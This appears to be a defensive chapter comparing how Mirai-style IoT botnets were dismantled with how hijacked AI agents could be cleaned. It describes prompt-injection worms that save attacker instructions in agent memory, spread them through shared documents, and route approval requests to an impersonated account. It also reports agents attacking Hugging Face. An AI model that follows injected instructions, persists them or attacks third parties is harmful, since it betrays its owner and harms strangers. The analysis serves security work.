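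## Removing the controller and fixing the weakness

Defenders can act against a botnet in three ways. They can clean a machine by removing the attacker's program or instructions from it. They can cut off the controller, usually by seizing the command servers, so that the machines receive no more orders. They can also repair the flaw that let the attacker in.

Restarting devices, seizing the command server and changing passwords were each not enough alone to deal with Mirai. Restarting an infected camera removed Mirai, but the factory password still worked, so another infected device could reinfect it. Seizing the command server would have stopped the orders but left Mirai running and the password unchanged. If an owner had changed the password without restarting the camera, Mirai would have stayed on it until the next power cut.

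### How Mirai declined

The number of infected devices rose from about 300,000 in September 2016 to a brief peak of 600,000, then fell to about 100,000 at the end of February 2017. Antonakakis and colleagues compared individual networks at the start and end of that period and found decreases totaling 232,698 devices and increases totaling only 10,500.

The number of infected devices fell by 38,589 (98.5%) at Telefónica Colombia, 16,791 (90.2%) at VNPT in Vietnam, and 14,150 (80.2%) at Claro. The researchers took these falls as a sign that some operators had acted, but did not establish what they did. An operator could have reduced infections without touching the cameras by blocking Telnet connections to its customers' devices. Nobody could then have logged in to them with a factory password, so a restart would have removed an infection for good.

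Any such action seems to have been local. Infections on Telefónica's Colombian network almost disappeared, while those on its Argentine network rose from about 100 to nearly 3,400.

The three networks with the largest decreases account for only 30% of the total decrease, and the reasons for the rest are unclear. Some of the remaining decrease may come from the counting method. The researchers counted devices that scanned in Mirai's distinctive way, so a camera taken over by different malware would also have dropped out of the count.

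The decline was much faster among the European routers that Mirai infected through a software flaw in late November. Networks such as Eircom and TalkTalk suddenly appeared among the most infected, then fell back by 10 December. Antonakakis and colleagues attribute this to prompt updates. The operators managed many of these routers themselves and could send out a fix, as Deutsche Telekom did during its outage, but nobody had the same control over the cameras.

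### Who could have repaired the cameras

Few of the people who could repair an infected camera had much reason to. The camera kept working, so its owner probably never noticed the infection, and the attacks harmed websites the owner might never have visited. The manufacturer could have written an update, but it had already sold the camera, and many models had no good way to receive updates. Companies such as Dyn had a very strong reason to want the cameras repaired, but no right to log in to them.

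Internet providers were in the best position to act because they could see the traffic, knew who their customers were and could block connections. They also had some reason to do so, since infected devices used up their capacity.

Antonakakis and colleagues suggested that manufacturers make devices update automatically and let owners register an email address for warnings. They also proposed that each device report its model and software version to the local network, so that a home router could one day block remote access to a vulnerable camera until it had an update. None of this would help for long after a manufacturer stopped supporting a product that people still used.

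### The 95,000 devices

Aisuru, which launched record-breaking attacks in 2025, grew partly by taking over machines that investigators had just freed from another botnet, Rapper Bot, which consisted mainly of video recorders and routers. On 6 August 2025, US investigators searched the Oregon home of a man accused of running Rapper Bot and took control of the botnet. Companies had reported no Rapper Bot attacks since then, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Oregon man charged with administering "Rapper Bot" DDoS-for-hire Botnet*, published on 19 August.

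McMillan (2025) reported in *The FBI Destroyed an Internet Weapon, but Criminals Picked Up the Pieces*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 15 September, that the action had freed "as many as 95,000 devices" for other criminals. The claim that an FBI takedown left 95,000 devices open to a rival comes from this article. The number matches the top of the U.S. Justice Department's estimate of 65,000 to 95,000 devices used by Rapper Bot. In its statement, the department credits the Defense Criminal Investigative Service with taking control and does not mention the FBI. Law in Action's *Overlords of the Internet*, which reprints parts of the article, gives a headline that begins "The Feds Destroyed" rather than "The FBI Destroyed".

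Damian Menscher, a Google engineer who co-wrote the USENIX study of Mirai, told McMillan that Aisuru took more than a quarter of them, or about 24,000 if the highest estimate is right. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* cites a count by Black Lotus Labs, a research group, in which Aisuru's daily active devices rose from about 50,000 to 200,000 within weeks. Most of the growth therefore probably came from elsewhere.

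The episode still shows that cutting off a controller without repairing the machines can leave them open to rival botnets. McMillan notes that a device can often belong to only one botnet at a time, so Rapper Bot had probably been keeping others out.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru appeared in late 2024, and in October 2025 its operators used it to start a second botnet, Kimwolf (KrebsOnSecurity (2026)). By January 2026, Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices, many of them unofficial Android TV streaming boxes. According to KrebsOnSecurity, it could also search an infected device's local network for other devices to infect. Mirai could reach only devices that answered connections from the internet, so a camera behind a home router was usually safe from Mirai but not from Kimwolf.

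Estimates of Aisuru's size differ as widely as early estimates of Mirai's did. Cloudflare put it at one to four million devices in the third quarter of 2025, at least five times Black Lotus Labs' daily figure. As with Mirai, a total for several months is higher than a daily count.

The attacks are easier to measure. Aisuru reached 29.7 terabits per second in the third quarter of 2025. According to PC Gamer's *'An unprecedented bombardment'* (2026), Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* recorded a new peak of 31.4 terabits per second in the following quarter, which the company attributed to Aisuru and Kimwolf. That peak was about 50 times the size of Mirai's attack on Krebs on Security. Newer devices have faster processors and connections, so a botnet can now send 50 times as much traffic without 50 times as many devices.

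### The March 2026 operation

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that the four botnets together comprised more than three million devices and had issued over 300,000 attack commands. U.S. investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers, while Canadian and German authorities targeted the botnets' operators.

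The operation aimed to stop the botnets from communicating, infecting more devices and launching attacks. The department did not announce any effort to clean or repair the three million devices, so other criminals could still compete for them. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) says that Nokia researchers had reported a new descendant of Mirai the day before the operation. It had infected tens of thousands of Android TV devices and was already removing rival malware from them. The new malware installed apps so that it could stay on a device, which meant a restart might no longer be enough to remove it.

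It is hard to tell how much the operation reduced attacks. Cloudflare (2026) reported blocking 130 attacks of more than 1 terabit per second in the first quarter of the year and 805 in the second, which began less than two weeks after the seizures. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, a drop that Cloudflare (2026) described as "possibly" a result of the operation. If so, the effect took more than three months to appear, and there were still nearly twice as many of these attacks as before the seizures.

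One possible explanation is that attackers changed their methods. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to public servers and forges the victim's address as the sender's, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. This takes far fewer machines than a direct flood. Cloudflare reported a shift towards reflection in the first half of 2026, but its main example was a rise in floods of requests to name servers, which Cloudflare itself describes as an attack that botnets carry out directly.

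Other police work could have contributed to the later fall. In April, authorities in 21 countries took down 53 domains used by booter services and similar businesses and targeted more than 75,000 of their customers. On 20 May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and the United States, and had not stood trial when KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported the arrest.

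Some evidence suggests that repairing the weakness helped. KrebsOnSecurity credits Synthient, a security startup, with helping to close a flaw that the Kimwolf botnet used to spread, and writes that researchers dramatically slowed the botnet. Unlike an arrest or a server seizure, a repair also keeps out the next criminal who tries the same method.

Mirai's descendants are still very active. In August 2026 Cloudflare blocked 57.23 petabytes of traffic it classified as Mirai, equal to 21% of the network-level attack traffic it blocked that quarter. One of these attacks lasted more than two days.

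A company that controls the devices' software can do more than the police can. In July 2026, Google acted against NetNut, a network that routed strangers' traffic through people's devices. Google disabled the accounts used to control the network and also acted on the devices through Play Protect, Android's built-in security program. But Google has less control over devices it has not certified, and many of Kimwolf's boxes were cheap, uncertified models.

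### Laws against shared passwords

California passed the first of the new device laws in 2018, and it took effect in 2020. It requires connected devices to have "reasonable security" features and, as *Governance of the Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020) points out, puts the burden on manufacturers instead of owners. A manufacturer can meet the password requirement by giving every unit a different password. *Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020) considers this a good rule because it is fairly easy to follow, needs little maintenance and stops the kind of attack that Mirai used.

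Britain's rules came into force on 29 April 2024. The government's guidance page, *Regulations*, lists three requirements: manufacturers may not use universal or easily guessed default passwords, they must publish how to report a security problem, and they must publish the minimum period for which they will supply updates. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* calls the law the world's first on the security of consumer connected products, although California's narrower law had already applied for four years when Britain's took effect.

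The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software as well as devices, entered into force on 10 December 2024. According to ComplexDiscovery (2026), its rules on the bodies that assess products have applied since 11 June 2026, but its main requirements will not apply until 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They report through a single website, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs and describes in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The site opened on the day the duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026).

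The EU Cyber Resilience Act requires products to be secure in their default settings and protected against unauthorised access. It does not mention passwords directly, but a camera with the same password as every other unit would be unlikely to pass. The Act also makes manufacturers deal with flaws after the sale, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. This gives them a reason, which they lacked in 2016, to repair devices.

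Shared passwords seem to have become less common. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026) examined six household devices and found no shared default passwords. The one camera, a Tapo C210, keeps its own account off until the owner creates a password. The study also cites an earlier survey of 270 devices, which found manufacturers' documentation for 170. According to that documentation, only 4.7% of the 170, or about eight, came with a default password, and smart TVs were the most likely to have one.

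These figures don't show that the laws caused the change. Neither study compared devices from before and after a law, and manufacturers may have been reacting to Mirai itself. The laws also do nothing for older cameras already in people's homes.

The laws have not prevented larger botnets either. Attackers have moved to weaknesses that a password rule does not cover. The botnet Nokia found in March 2026 entered TV boxes through a debugging service left open to the internet. In November Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes sold with malicious software on them (KrebsOnSecurity), which strong passwords would not have prevented.

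### Cutting off a hijacked agent's controller

The best way to cut off the controller of hijacked AI agents depends on how the agents get their orders. In Rehberger's "prompt-based botnet", the agents collected tasks from his server. If defenders seized such a server's web address, the agents would stop receiving tasks. The controller could set up a replacement server in minutes, but agents that knew only the old address would not find it. Seizing an address would not help if the orders arrived in ordinary emails or shared documents.

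A company can also revoke the agent's keys, which removes its access to mailboxes and databases but leaves the attacker's instructions in its memory. Cancelling the Drift tokens stopped the thief because he or she was using them directly. If an attacker controls the agent itself, the company has to clean the agent before issuing new keys, or the attacker can use those too.

The provider of a commercial model can suspend an agent's account, which stops both the attacker's work and the owner's. That may be acceptable for one account, but suspending a whole model would also stop every healthy agent that runs on it. If 1% of the agents were hijacked, the suspension would stop 99 healthy agents for every hijacked one.

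### Cleaning an agent

Restarting an agent may not clean it. The infected agents in *AgentWorm* had saved the attacker's instructions in files, so they kept them through several restarts. The owner has to find and remove the instructions from the agent's notes, the files it loads at the start of each session, its scheduled tasks and its add-ons.

Searching for the attacker's exact words may not work, because some agents condense what they have read into general lessons. Restoring all the files from an earlier copy is more reliable, but the owner has to know when the hijacking happened and will lose everything useful the agent has saved since. If the agent installed ordinary malware, the owner has to clean the computer as well.

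The agent may also have copied the instructions into documents for colleagues, as the assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* did. If a company cleaned the agent but left those documents in place, they could infect it again, much as Mirai could reinfect a restarted camera that still had its old password.

### Repairing the weakness in an agent

Developers can fix an ordinary software flaw in an agent framework with an update, but nobody has found a complete fix for prompt injection. Better training only makes an agent less likely to follow injected instructions.

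Suppose a cleaned agent reads one malicious text a day, and each text has the same independent chance of hijacking it. At the 2.87% success rate that OpenAI published for indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol, the agent would last about 35 days on average before someone hijacked it again. At 0.1%, it would last about 1,000 days. These figures are rough because repeated attacks are not really independent, but they show that a more resistant model can make cleaning worthwhile even if the weakness remains.

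The software around the model can provide firmer protection. *AgentWorm* never succeeded when OpenClaw's sandbox was on, and coding tools rarely fetched a made-up address if they searched for the real one first. A company can also require a person's approval before an agent sends payments or publishes code, but this only works if the request goes to the real owner. At ServiceNow, the agent asked for approval from the user account that the researcher was impersonating.

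### Hosted agents and agents that people run themselves

A company that runs agents on its own servers can stop every customer's agents, search their stored notes and install a fix. The main difficulty is noticing that something is wrong.

When people run their own agents, different parties handle these tasks. If an OpenClaw agent on a laptop uses a commercial model, the model's provider can suspend the account. But the provider cannot delete the attacker's notes from the laptop, and the owner might connect the same agent, notes included, to a different model. OpenClaw's developers can publish a fix, but the owner has to install it.

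If the model also runs on the owner's machine, no provider can stop the agent. The exposed Ollama servers are most like Mirai's cameras in this respect. A forgotten agent that uses a commercial model will stop when its owner's payment fails, but one with a local model can keep running as long as the computer is on.

Even owners who can update their software often don't, as Censys found when it counted n8n servers with critical flaws. Those servers often belong to companies, which have more to lose than a camera owner does.

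Owners of agents have a stronger reason to act than owners of cameras did. A hijacked agent can leak its owner's email or spend its owner's money, while an infected camera mainly harmed strangers. This reason is much weaker if the controller uses the agent only against other people.

### Guidance on securing agents

Much of the official guidance concerns limiting what a hijacked agent can do. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for programmers, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The risks include attackers changing an agent's goals, misusing its identity and permissions, and poisoning its memory. The list helps with planning because it treats memory as a separate thing to protect, which a company used to revoking passwords might overlook.

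The same month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned more bluntly in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that prompt injection may never have a fix comparable to the one for SQL injection. In that older attack, text typed into a website becomes a command to its database. Programmers can prevent it by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model has no such separation. The centre advised developers to assume that a model can be confused and to use ordinary software to limit the damage.

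In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on how companies could identify each agent, decide what it may do and record its actions. The paper proposed a project and asked for comments, so it imposed no requirements. Giving each agent its own identity would avoid the problems of many agents sharing one account.

None of this guidance is binding, and it will reach companies with security staff much more easily than people who install agents at home. Roughly the same problem led California and Britain to regulate camera manufacturers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software products, so it may extend this approach to commercial agent software from December 2027. Free software that volunteers maintain will be harder to regulate this way.

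### Who is liable

In the Mirai cases, courts punished the people who built the botnets or carried out attacks, and Lonestar sued those it held responsible for the campaign against it. California is instead suing OpenAI, the company that made and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The state filed the case on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

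The case tests liability for agents, but not for hijacked ones, because no outsider was directing the agents involved. If a stranger's email made a customer's agent attack a third company, a court would have to divide responsibility between the attacker, the customer, the developer of the agent's software and the provider of the model. The customer might have ignored an update, or the developer might have left the sandbox off by default.

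A ruling on what OpenAI should have foreseen could still matter in such a case. Model providers now publish how often prompt injections succeed against their models. A company that has reported a success rate of 2.87% would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen any of its customers' agents following an attacker's instructions, and it might regret publishing the figure.
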